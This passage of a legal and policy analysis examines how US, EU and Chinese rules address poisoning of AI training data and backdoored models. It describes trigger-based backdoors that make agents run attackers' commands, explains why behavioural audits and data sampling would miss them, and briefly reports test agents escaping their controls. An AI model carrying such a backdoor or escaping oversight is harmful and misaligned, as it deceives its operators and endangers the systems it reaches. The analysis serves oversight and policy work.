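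A second memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), deals specifically with AI. Its definition of AI security covers the whole "AI technology stack", including "data pipelines and labeling systems", so it would also cover the paid raters who judge a model's answers. The Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War and the NSA director had until 3 October to draft baseline AI security practices and send them to White House officials for review. If those practices exist, they do not appear to be public.

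NSPM-11 also requires agency heads to terminate contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its policy, which calls for reliable and robust AI. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year. Missing one batch of poisoned data would not amount to such a pattern. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that the policy's main principles will become contract requirements, which would give officials more precise terms to enforce. No publicly known use of either memorandum has concerned training data.

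### Liability for false claims

A contractor that promises security and does not deliver it can be liable under the False Claims Act. Anyone who submits a claim for federal money knowing it is false, or with reckless disregard for whether it is true, owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. The falsehood must be material to the government's decision to pay. A private whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered.

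The leading cybersecurity case is *United States ex rel. Markus v. Aerojet Rocketdyne*. Brian Markus, who had run cybersecurity compliance at the rocket-engine maker, alleged that it had misled the government about its compliance with the security rules in its contracts. The company replied that it had told its customers it was not fully compliant, but in 2019 a federal court in California let the case proceed because a partial disclosure could still mislead. Aerojet settled for $9 million in 2022, soon after the trial began, so no court ruled on whether it was liable. Markus received $2.61 million. None of the cybersecurity settlements the Justice Department has announced since is known to have concerned training data.

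Because the act punishes false statements about security rather than weak security alone, the wording of a supplier's certificate matters. A supplier that signs the allied agencies' certificate about "known compromised data" risks little, but one that certifies it screened every file takes on real legal risk if it screened only a sample. Contractors' lawyers will probably advise their clients to use the agencies' wording unless the buyer insists on more.

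### Deceptive claims to customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whether or not the company sells to the government. In *FTC v. Wyndham*, the agency sued a hotel group after hackers broke in three times and reached the card details of more than 600,000 customers. It alleged that the group had overstated its security and that its poor protection of customer data was unfair. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that poor cybersecurity can be an unfair practice, and the company then settled.

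In 2018 an appeals court limited what the FTC can order. It struck down an order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a reasonable security programme, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. An order to "take reasonable steps against data poisoning" would probably fail for the same reason, while an order to record the address and date of every scraped page would be much easier to defend.

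The FTC has acted on an allegedly false claim about training data, but not on one about the data's security. In 2024 it accused IntelliVision of falsely advertising that it had trained its facial-recognition software on millions of faces. The agency alleged that the company had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. The case, which ended in a settlement, suggests that the FTC could treat "we screen all our training data" as a claim that needs evidence. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can fine one for breaching the order that follows.

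### Negligence

Someone harmed by a poisoned model could also sue its developer for negligence under state law. The plaintiff would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it and caused the harm. Published guidance can be evidence of what a careful company does, though it is not conclusive.

In *Dittman v. UPMC*, employees of a Pennsylvania medical group sued after criminals stole their personal details and used them to file false tax returns. The state's supreme court held in 2018 that an employer that stores such data on an internet-connected system must take reasonable care to protect it. The court did not decide whether UPMC had done so, and its ruling did not rely on NIST guidance. An Ohio law passed the same year gives guidance a more direct role. A business can defend itself against a data-breach suit by showing that its security programme reasonably conforms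 to a recognised framework, such as SP 800-53. The defence covers breaches of personal data and would not obviously help the developer of a poisoned model.

No known negligence judgment concerns poisoned training data. Plaintiffs would struggle to trace a model's output to particular documents, and most of the allied agencies' advice on screening is qualified by phrases such as "as much as possible". The plaintiffs' best evidence would be a developer's failure to check downloaded data against its published hash. Both NIST and the allied agencies recommend this check, and software can do it automatically. A developer that skipped it and trained on images from an expired domain would have to explain why. It could answer that most downloaders also skip the check, but in the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court found tugboat owners at fault for not carrying radios, although few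 of their competitors had them. The developer could better argue that a strict check would also discard many harmless images.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of control, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses it, and a committee of the board oversees the arrangement.

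None of the four commitments mentions training data. The first could still catch some poisoned models, because the companies promise to monitor their models' "capabilities and alignment" and to ensure that they do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways". An agent that issued an attacker's command, like those Hu and colleagues built, would violate that commitment. An auditor who tested only the agent's behaviour would probably miss the problem unless the tests happened to contain the trigger. The accord does not specify the auditor's method or require anyone to inspect the training data.

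The accord is not legally enforceable because it is neither a statute nor a regulation, and no agency can penalise a signatory for breaching it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it names no common auditor or testing method. The signatories accepted that turning its steps into law might later make sense. Until then, the most plausible legal consequence is indirect. If a company advertised that an outside auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive.

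### A contractor that trains on scraped data

Suppose a small company wins a $2 million contract with the Department of War to build a tool that summarises foreign shipping news for supply planners. The company downloads an open model, scrapes 40,000 pages from trade forums and news sites, and fine-tunes the model on them. An attacker has planted text on 1,000 of those pages, so the tool leaves out reports of port closures whenever the news mentions a certain shipping line.

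| Possible duty | Does it apply today? | Who could act on a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect sensitive defence information under SP 800-171 and report cyber incidents | Yes, if the company handles such information | Contracting officer |
| Assess its own security under CMMC | Yes, if the contract asks for it | Contracting officer, and the Justice Department if the assessment is false |
| Follow the section 1513 framework on data poisoning | Not until the department writes it and puts it into contracts | Nobody yet |
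| Supply a truthful, neutral model | Yes, if the contract includes the new terms | Contracting officer, after giving notice |
| Meet the rules for national security systems | Only if the tool counts as one, and then mainly through the contract | The department and the NSA |
| Record sources and screen the scraped pages | Only if the contract says so | Contracting officer |

The first two duties are the most likely to apply, but neither would stop this attack. They protect sensitive information that the government gives the company or that the company creates for the government, and the scraped pages were public. The company could therefore train on the poisoned text and still pass an honest self-assessment.

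The company's legal position depends largely on what it told the department. If it truthfully said that it had scraped 40,000 pages in March and run an ordinary spam filter over them, it has probably breached nothing. If it certified that staff had reviewed every page when they had reviewed only 400, the Justice Department or a whistleblower could sue under the False Claims Act. If a court found the tool worthless and the false certificate material to payment, the company could owe three times the $2 million, or $6 million, plus a penalty for each false invoice.

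Investigators would also need the pages, and the department might have no right to them. National Law Review notes that defence contracts often leave open questions such as who owns the training data and the fine-tuned weights, and that the standard clauses on data rights were not designed for AI. If a contractor deleted the pages after delivery, the department could be left with a suspect model and no way to find the source of the problem.

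A sailor hurt because the tool hid a port closure could sue the company for negligence, but the company could raise a defence that the Supreme Court recognised in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. Under this defence, a military contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers known to the contractor but not to the government. If the contract had no terms on training data, the defence would be harder to use, because the government would not have approved a specification for the part that failed.

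## Data-poisoning duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions data poisoning, and it binds companies whether or not they sell to a government. Under American law, the company that scraped shipping news for the Pentagon had to screen its pages only if its contract said so. The Act entered into force in 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The passage on poisoning applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, which face strict rules because of how people use them. Other articles govern general-purpose AI models, the large models on which companies build many such systems.

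### The wording of Article 15(5)

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The fifth paragraph of the European Commission's official online copy, *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The provider, which is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must choose technical solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. These "shall include, where appropriate," measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack. They include manipulation of the training data set, which the Act calls data poisoning, and of pre-trained components used in training, which it calls model poisoning.

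The phrase "where appropriate" gives the provider the most room. A company that trains on 5,000 readings from its own machines might reasonably do little beyond restricting access to them. A company that scrapes its examples from the open web would struggle to argue that measures against poisoning were inappropriate, because the solutions have to match the risks. The paragraph lists no measures that are always appropriate, so the provider decides first and an inspector can only dispute the decision afterwards.

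The Act's data-poisoning duty covers only deliberate acts because it refers to "attacks". According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), machine-learning research on robustness deals with unintended changes in a model's outputs, whether or not an adversary caused them. The Act instead covers errors and faults in Article 15(4), which requires systems to be as resilient as possible, and attacks in Article 15(5). If a contractor labels 500 good job applications "reject", the provider may never learn whether the contractor was careless or malicious, so providers would be wise to look for bad labels without waiting for evidence of a motive.

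The sentence on poisoning is better read as covering insiders, such as an employee who has permission to edit the data, because it does not repeat the general duty's phrase "unauthorised third parties", which might seem to exclude them.

The Act defines "training data" broadly, as data used to train a system by fitting its learnable parameters (artificialintelligenceact.eu). This includes fine-tuning examples, and human ratings if the provider trains on them, but not data used only to test the finished system. Removing every example containing a trigger from the test data would therefore not count as data poisoning under the Act, although the general duty might still apply.

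The words "used in training" raise a similar problem for model poisoning. A provider that fine-tunes an open model has clearly used a pre-trained component in training, but one that only writes instructions for a commercial model arguably has not, even though a backdoor in that model would do just as much harm. The list of threats ends with "model flaws", which could cover this case, but the paragraph does not define the term.

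### What an inspector could ask for

Suppose a company builds a tool to screen job applicants by fine-tuning an open model on 60,000 old applications, which a contractor has labelled "invite" or "reject". Article 15(5) requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, and each of these five verbs suggests different evidence.

| Verb | Evidence that an inspector could request |
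|---|---|
| Prevent | The list of accepted sources, and of the people who can change labels |
| Detect | Hash checks on stored files, and results from a test in which the company planted false labels |
| Respond to | A record of an alert, showing who examined it and whether training stopped |
| Resolve | The list of examples removed, and the date of retraining |
| Control for | Limits on what the tool can do alone, such as human review of rejections |

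The Act does not specifically require any of this evidence, so a provider could offer something else and argue that it served the same purpose. A recital (an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble), reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives security controls as an example of suitable measures, so a provider could borrow from a catalogue such as NIST's SP 800-53. Those controls would protect stored files well but would be weak against poisoned labels.

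The most useful item in the table is the test with planted labels, because it measures whether the company's screening works. Checklists tend to require less. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a list of evidence from a German research institute, includes yes-or-no items such as whether the provider has completed and recorded its robustness tests. An inspector who checked only such items would learn that a report existed, but not whether anyone had tested for poisoning.

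Article 10 adds data governance duties for high-risk systems, including duties on the origin of the data. Providers must also draw up technical documentation. Together these should give the inspector a record of where the 60,000 applications came from, which the company could use to trace a bad batch. However, an accurate record of origin would not show that the labels were right. The record also needs detail, since a provider could give the origin as only "public websites". Britain's voluntary code is more exact and recommends recording the address and time for each scraped page.

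### Duties on general-purpose models

The developer of the open model has different obligations, mainly under Articles 53 and 55, which the European Commission summarises in a set of questions and answers. Providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation for the companies that build on the model, and supply it to the authorities on request. Article 53(2) exempts free and open-source models from this duty if their parameters are public and they do not pose systemic risk. All providers, including exempt ones, must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. The Commission's summary does not mention poisoning.

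The public summary follows an official template. IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from the Maltese data protection commissioner, explains that the summary lists the main data collections used to train the model. If somebody found poison in a listed collection, the job-screening company could check whether its base model was at risk, but it couldn't learn whether the developer's filters had removed the bad pages. The summary mainly serves copyright holders, and like California's disclosure law, it gives the public a general account of a model's data. It could also help an attacker choose which collection to poison, though the leading candidates, such as Common Crawl, are already well known.

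The cybersecurity duty matters more for poisoning, but it covers few models. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) gives the threshold for systemic risk as 10^25 FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations used in training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The largest model in the 250-document study had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, so

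6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10^22 operations.

This is about one five-hundredth of the threshold. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk for other reasons, such as its effect on the EU market. Unless it does, the developer of a model similar in size to those on which researchers have demonstrated these attacks has no cybersecurity duty under Article 55. The developer must produce a copyright policy and a summary, plus technical documentation if the model is not open-source.

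### Poisoning in the Code of Practice

A developer can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that it meets Articles 53 and 55, although following the Code is not conclusive proof. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk, and most of its security measures protect the model's parameters. Under Commitment 6, which is aimed at unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, signatories agree to keep a register of every stored copy of the parameters, encrypt them and limit who can access them. These measures do little against poisoned data, because a poisoner changes the parameters indirectly and never needs to see them.

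Two passages deal directly with corrupted training data. Measure 3.1 commits signatories to gather information about each systemic risk "using methods such as" web searches, literature reviews, expert interviews and reviews of training data. The Code gives "indications of data poisoning or tampering" as an example of what a training-data review could look for. Such a review is one of eight suggested methods, so a signatory could use the others and never look at its data.

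The firmer commitment in Appendix 4.4 is the closest the Code comes to a poisoning duty for frontier developers. Signatories will check "training data for indications of tampering" to reduce the risk of sabotage. Under Measure 6.2, a signatory that does something else must achieve the same objective and justify the substitute in the Model Report it gives to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models.

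However, the check has several weaknesses. It is listed under insider threats, including sabotage by AI models themselves. It could catch a changed label in a stored file, but not the poisoned newspaper comment, because the crawler copied that comment correctly. Samwald and colleagues do not specify how much data a signatory should check or how well the check should work.

A model is also exempt from all of Commitment 6 if it is less capable than any model whose parameters are available for anyone to download. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model instead, but much less sense for poisoning, because a backdoor in a weaker model can still harm its users.

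The required security measures may also come too late. Signatories may phase them in as a model's capabilities grow. A model has few capabilities at the start of pretraining, so a developer could argue that strict security can wait. By the time the developer begins to check for poisoning, the model may already have learned from poisoned data.

Other parts of the Code could help after a poisoning. Signatories commit to giving evaluation teams relevant training data where appropriate, which could let an outside evaluator look for planted text as well as test the model's behaviour. They also commit to reporting serious incidents. If a model is involved in causing a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must make its first report within five days of learning of the model's involvement. The full report must contain a root cause analysis. Unlike the American incident guidance of October 2026,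 the Code makes no exception for models that an adversary has corrupted, but it does not list the training data among the records to keep for an investigation.

### How large is the gap?

The Act therefore places its explicit poisoning duty on the job-screening company, not on the developer of the underlying model. An attacker could, for example, plant text in that model's pretraining data so that it undervalues graduates of one university. The company must take appropriate measures against model poisoning, but it has never seen the pretraining data and probably could not search it. The developer has the data but owes the company no equivalent duty.

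The company would have trouble getting evidence from the developer. The developer of an open-source model without systemic risk does not have to give the company technical documentation. If the model poses systemic risk, the company is entitled to the documentation, but the fuller account of risks and security measures is in the Model Report. Developers submit Model Reports through EU SEND, a platform that the European Commission describes as ensuring confidentiality. The Code asks for a public summary only where one is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and signatories may remove sensitive details. The company can complain to the AI Office if it thinks the developer has broken the Act, but it would first need a reason to suspect a problem.

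The gap is arguably smaller than it looks. Article 55 doesn't name poisoning, but a developer whose training pipeline accepted altered files without any checks would hardly have "adequate cybersecurity". The appendix on tampering supports this reading, and Samwald and colleagues ask readers to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The duty to mitigate systemic risk also applies whatever the source. The Code's four specified risks include cyber offence and loss of control. Agents like those Hu and colleagues built, with a hidden trigger that makes them run an attacker's commands, could plausibly create both at a large enough scale. Article 15(5) also applies directly to a developer that sells its own high-risk system.

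This argument is persuasive for a dangerous backdoor in one of the largest models. It is weak for the university example, since a slight bias against some graduates probably isn't a systemic risk. It fails for models below the threshold unless the Commission has classified them as posing a systemic risk for another reason. A developer of a smaller open model can therefore comply with the Act without screening its data for poison. Every provider that builds a high-risk system on that model then inherits any poisoning and is badly placed to find it.

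### Standards and dates

Article 15(5) sets no pass mark, whereas China applies numerical tests to training data. A harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard that companies can follow to show they comply with a law, could supply one. The ETSI standard based on the British code would have to be harmonised before it could serve this purpose.

A harmonised cybersecurity standard would have to fill in the details that the Act omits to make the poisoning duty concrete. It could require a provider to plant a set number of poisoned examples and report how many its filters caught, or specify the evidence a provider should obtain about a base model. A standard that only repeated the duty to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" poisoning would give inspectors little help. Article 15(2) also tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for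 accuracy and robustness. It does not mention cybersecurity, so a benchmark for resistance to poisoning would have to come under "any other relevant performance metrics".

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It did not change the sentence on data poisoning. No authority can yet penalise the job-screening company under that sentence, but the company may already be collecting its training data. If it doesn't record where each application came from as it arrives, it may be unable to reconstruct the record in 2027.

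Duties on new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Powers and penalties

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most other AI systems. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office also supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

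For general-purpose models, enforcement can escalate in steps. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to supply documents and any further information needed to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55. If this material is insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also demand corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can also evaluate a model before release.

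A request for information under Article 91 is more useful against poisoning than an evaluation, which would probably miss a backdoor unless the evaluators happened upon the trigger. The request could cover how a developer checks for tampering, what share of its data the check covers and how many planted documents the check catches. The developer could answer these questions even if nobody knew whether the model contained a backdoor.

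| Duty | Who must act | When authorities can enforce it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures against data and model poisoning, Article 15(5) | Providers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 in regulated products | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Documentation and public summary, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models (open-source models without systemic risk need no documentation) | Since 2 August 2026, with a further year for older models | €15 million or 3% |
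| Risk mitigation and cybersecurity, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Since 2 August 2026, with a further year for older models | €15 million or 3% |

The first fine falls under Article 99. Its amount comes from myctrl.tools' *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance checklist whose deadline predates the Omnibus. The other two fall under Article 101. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that the higher of the two amounts applies when a large model's security is inadequate. The percentage exceeds the fixed sum when annual turnover is above €500 million, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million.

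The Act sets the same maximum fine for ignoring an Article 91 request, or for answering one with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, as for inadequate security. Under Article 99(5), a provider of an AI system that misleads a national authority can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

According to Mondaq, the Commission can fine a provider for an intentional or negligent breach. A developer that screened its data carefully but missed 250 poisoned documents would have a strong defence, since nobody has a reliable way of finding them all. That defence would not be available to a developer that had never screened its data, at least if the Commission accepted that adequate cybersecurity includes screening.

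### The first information requests

The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026. Mondaq dates the first formal requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, says the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to the Commission, such requests come before any formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

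According to Mondaq, the Commission required more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content to explain how they complied with the duty to publish them and with copyright rules. It also sent requests, some of them to developers of the most advanced models, about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* describes the security questions as covering measures to stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model. None of the known questions concerns how developers screen their training data for poison.

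This emphasis probably reflects recent security incidents. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests came only weeks after several well-publicised ones at leading AI companies. Poisoning has caused no comparable public incident at a large commercial developer.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about test agents that had escaped their controls and entered other companies' systems. The Office asked how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as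 the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Regulators are even less likely to hear about a poisoned dataset, because it may produce no visible event for months.

The second round also covered how the companies had changed their security practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter describes an open letter from civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urging the EU to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to check those declarations.

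Virkkunen said in November that the Commission could open investigations. By early December 2026 it had imposed no publicly known fine on a general-purpose model provider under the Act, and no known enforcement step had involved poisoned training data.

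## China's numerical tests for training data

China sets numerical pass marks for training data, which the EU's sentence on data poisoning does not. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to sample its training data and report what share of the sample passed. But most of the tests check for prohibited content, such as pornography or calls to overthrow the socialist system, which a poisoned document may not contain.

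### From the Interim Measures to a national standard

The legal basis for the tests is China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Seven ministries and regulators, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company that develops a model for research or its own use is exempt as long as it doesn't offer the service to the public there.

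Article 7 of the Measures requires providers to use training data from lawful sources and to take effective measures to make it more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. The April 2023 draft went further by making providers responsible for the legitimacy of the sources of their pretraining and fine-tuning data, but regulators removed that wording (Library of Congress, 2023). The Measures do not mention poisoning, and they contain no percentage that an inspector could check.

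The percentages are in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document known as TC260-003. TC260 is the national standards committee for cybersecurity. In April 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration jointly issued a national standard based on this document, SAMR's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025. On the same day they issued a companion standard on pretraining and fine-tuning data, GB/T 45652-2025 (SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025)). Both took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks them as recommended, while mandatory standards carry "GB" alone.

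### The tests in order

In GB/T 45654, a source is a domain name, a data supplier, an open dataset or something similar. The company tests each source and then the combined data.

| Stage | What the company does | Limit or pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Before collection | Samples the source at random | Refuse the source if more than 5% of the content is unlawful or harmful |
| After collection | Samples what it collected from that source | Do not train on the source if more than 5% is unlawful or harmful |
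| Before training | Filters all the data, for example with keywords, classifiers and spot checks by people | None |
| Assessment by hand | Has people check at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% pass |
| Assessment by software | Runs keywords and classifiers over at least 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% pass |

SAMR lists 31 risks in an appendix. The two source tests use 29 of them, which fall into four groups: content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and violations of other people's rights. The other two risks, inaccurate and unreliable content, concern services with special safety needs, such as medical information services.

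Suppose a developer wants to collect the newspaper site where a stranger has posted a poisoned comment. It samples 500 pages and finds unlawful content on 10 of them (2%), so it may collect the site. It then samples 500 of the collected pages. If 26 of them (5.2%) contain unlawful content, it must leave the whole site out of training. If 25 do (exactly 5%), it may keep the site and rely on its filters to remove the bad pages. The developer does not look for the poisoned comment at either stage.

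SAMR does not fix the size of these source samples, so a company could check only 20 pages. Assessors need to review only 10% of the company's records of such tests. A company can also treat a whole open dataset as one source, so if it downloads a ready-made web crawl, the average for the whole crawl could hide a single site full of unlawful material.

The figures have hardly changed since 2024. TC260 set the sample sizes and the 96% and 98% pass marks as requirements, but GB/T 45654 puts them in an appendix marked "for reference". The companion standard includes them in its main text, as part of the method for assessing pretraining and fine-tuning data.

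### Records of origin

The 2025 standards are stricter about records than about content. Under GB/T 45654, an assessor picks at least 1,000 items from the data that the company collected itself, and the check fails if any item lacks a collection record with details such as a timestamp and the source. For open datasets, the company must comply with the licence or hold an authorisation. It may use bought data only if it has a contract and the supplier's commitments on source, quality and safety, with supporting material. By contrast, the allied agencies only suggest that buyers "strongly consider" asking for a certificate.

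Under a note in GB/T 45654, if a dataset consists of links, the company must treat what it downloads from them as data it collected itself. It therefore needs its own record of each download, and a timestamp would show whether it fetched an image before or after an attacker bought the link's expired domain.

The companion standard adds that a developer must record the address of any website it collects from. After processing, assessors sample at least 1,000 items from each type of source and check that each item from the web still carries the address of its page. This goes further than the British code, because the address must stay attached through the steps between collection and training. For fine-tuning examples written by another AI model, the developer must record the model's provider and version, the date, and an identifier for the data. If the model later turned out to have a backdoor,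 the developer could find the examples that model had written.

Another rule in the companion standard is poorly suited to web data. Each type of data must come from several sources, and each source must supply at least 1% of that type. Text in each language counts as a separate type. If every website counted as a source, a developer could use at most 100 websites for its text in each language. The assessment method instead refers to each kind of source, so a developer could meet the minimum by counting all websites together.

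### Why a recommended standard matters

GB/T standards are voluntary on their own, but Article 17 of the Measures gives GB/T 45654 its force. It requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, describes TC260-003 as setting a clear standard for that assessment. SAMR says that GB/T 45654 supports filing.

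Under TC260-003, a company can do the assessment itself or hire a third party. It marks each provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", attaches evidence, and submits the report when it files. If the company does the assessment itself, at least three people sign the report: its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment, and the person in charge of the legal part.

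A failed test doesn't automatically end the application. The company can explain that another measure achieves the same effect, or describe how it plans to comply. A developer whose manual sample scored 95% could still file, and the regulator would judge the explanation.

TC260-003 also required a company building on someone else's foundation model to choose one already filed with the regulator, but GB/T 45654 has no equivalent clause. Such a rule would give the EU's job-screening company at least some assurance about its base model.

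Once a service is running, Article 19 lets inspectors require the company to explain the sources and types of its training data and its labelling rules. Article 21 refers to penalties in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, publish criticism and order corrections. If a company refuses or the case is serious, they order it to suspend the service.

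Outsiders cannot easily tell how often the data tests decide a case. The CAC publishes lists of services that have completed filing, but not of those it has rejected. Its 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI targeted poor management of training data, among other problems, and that June it reported action against more than 3,500 AI products. That total covers every kind of violation, so it does not show how many cases involved training data. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which published the English translation of SAMR's main standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

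### Where the rules name poisoning

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". CSET's translators mostly chose "safety" because the standard mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage. Political control is also a large part of the standard's purpose. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on information content.

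TC260-003 does not mention poisoning or backdoors. GB/T 45654 requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and to deal with any they find, for example by further fine-tuning. An assessor checks that the company has a technical plan for this and records of carrying it out. SAMR sets no method, frequency or pass mark, and nobody has a reliable test for backdoors, so a company could comply by running a weak test every month.

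The companion standard is the only one of the three that mentions poisoned data. It describes attackers who insert many mislabelled or irrelevant examples to make the model worse overall, and attackers who insert examples with particular features to make it err on particular inputs. These correspond closely to NIST's availability and targeted classes, though the second description could also fit a backdoor. Most of the duties on content and records use "shall" (应), but the standard uses "should" (宜) for screening for poisoned data and repairing or removing it. An assessor checks the system logs for signs that the developer did so, but SAMR makes this item optional, so a developer that never screened for poisoned data can still pass.

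The rules on labelling may protect better against a malicious rater than either clause. GB/T 45654 bars people from reviewing items they labelled themselves, and a reviewer must approve every item meant to make the model safer. A rater who marked harmful answers as good whenever a secret word appeared would need a colleague to approve each one. For other labelled data, the standard requires only a manual check of a sample from each batch and sets no minimum sample size.

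TC260 also writes a broader, non-binding framework on AI risks and countermeasures. Its first edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), lists poisoning among the risks to training data, including tampering and the injection of errors by attackers. The September 2025 edition kept the overall structure and added detail, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the third edition came out on 14 September 2026.

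TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) discusses poisoning through generative engine optimisation, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a Korean commentary. Generative engine optimisation means publishing pages designed to make chatbots repeat a claim or recommend a product. Such pages can end up in a training set, but they can also influence a finished model that reads them while answering a user, which tests on training data cannot prevent. In the framework's preface, the committee says it aims to build consensus on good practice. OhmyNews describes the framework's ideas as passing into national standards and then into rules for each industry, which could give them some force.

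A policy on AI agents that the CAC and two other central bodies issued in May 2026 calls on developers to guard against data poisoning, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. If that standard included a test for poisoned data, developers would have to comply with it.

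### 250 documents in a billion

Suppose a developer has a training set of one billion documents, and 250 of them are poisoned, the number that planted a crude backdoor in the 2025 study. The chance that a random document is clean is 0.99999975. The chance that a manual sample of 4,000 contains at least one poisoned document is therefore

1 − 0.99999975^4,000 ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1%.

In 999 cases out of 1,000, the sample of 4,000 documents would contain no poisoned ones. Reviewers would have to read about 12 million to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. At one document a minute, that would take about 100 years of full-time work, compared with 67 hours for the sample.

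Sample size is only part of the problem. The software check covers 10% of the data, or 100 million documents, which would include about 25 of the poisoned ones. The data would still pass, because the software looks for the listed risks and up to 2% of the sample, or 2 million documents, may fail. The manual check allows 160 failures in 4,000 documents, so even if reviewers could recognise every poisoned document, an attacker would have to poison about 4% of the data, or 40 million documents, before those documents alone were likely to make the data fail.

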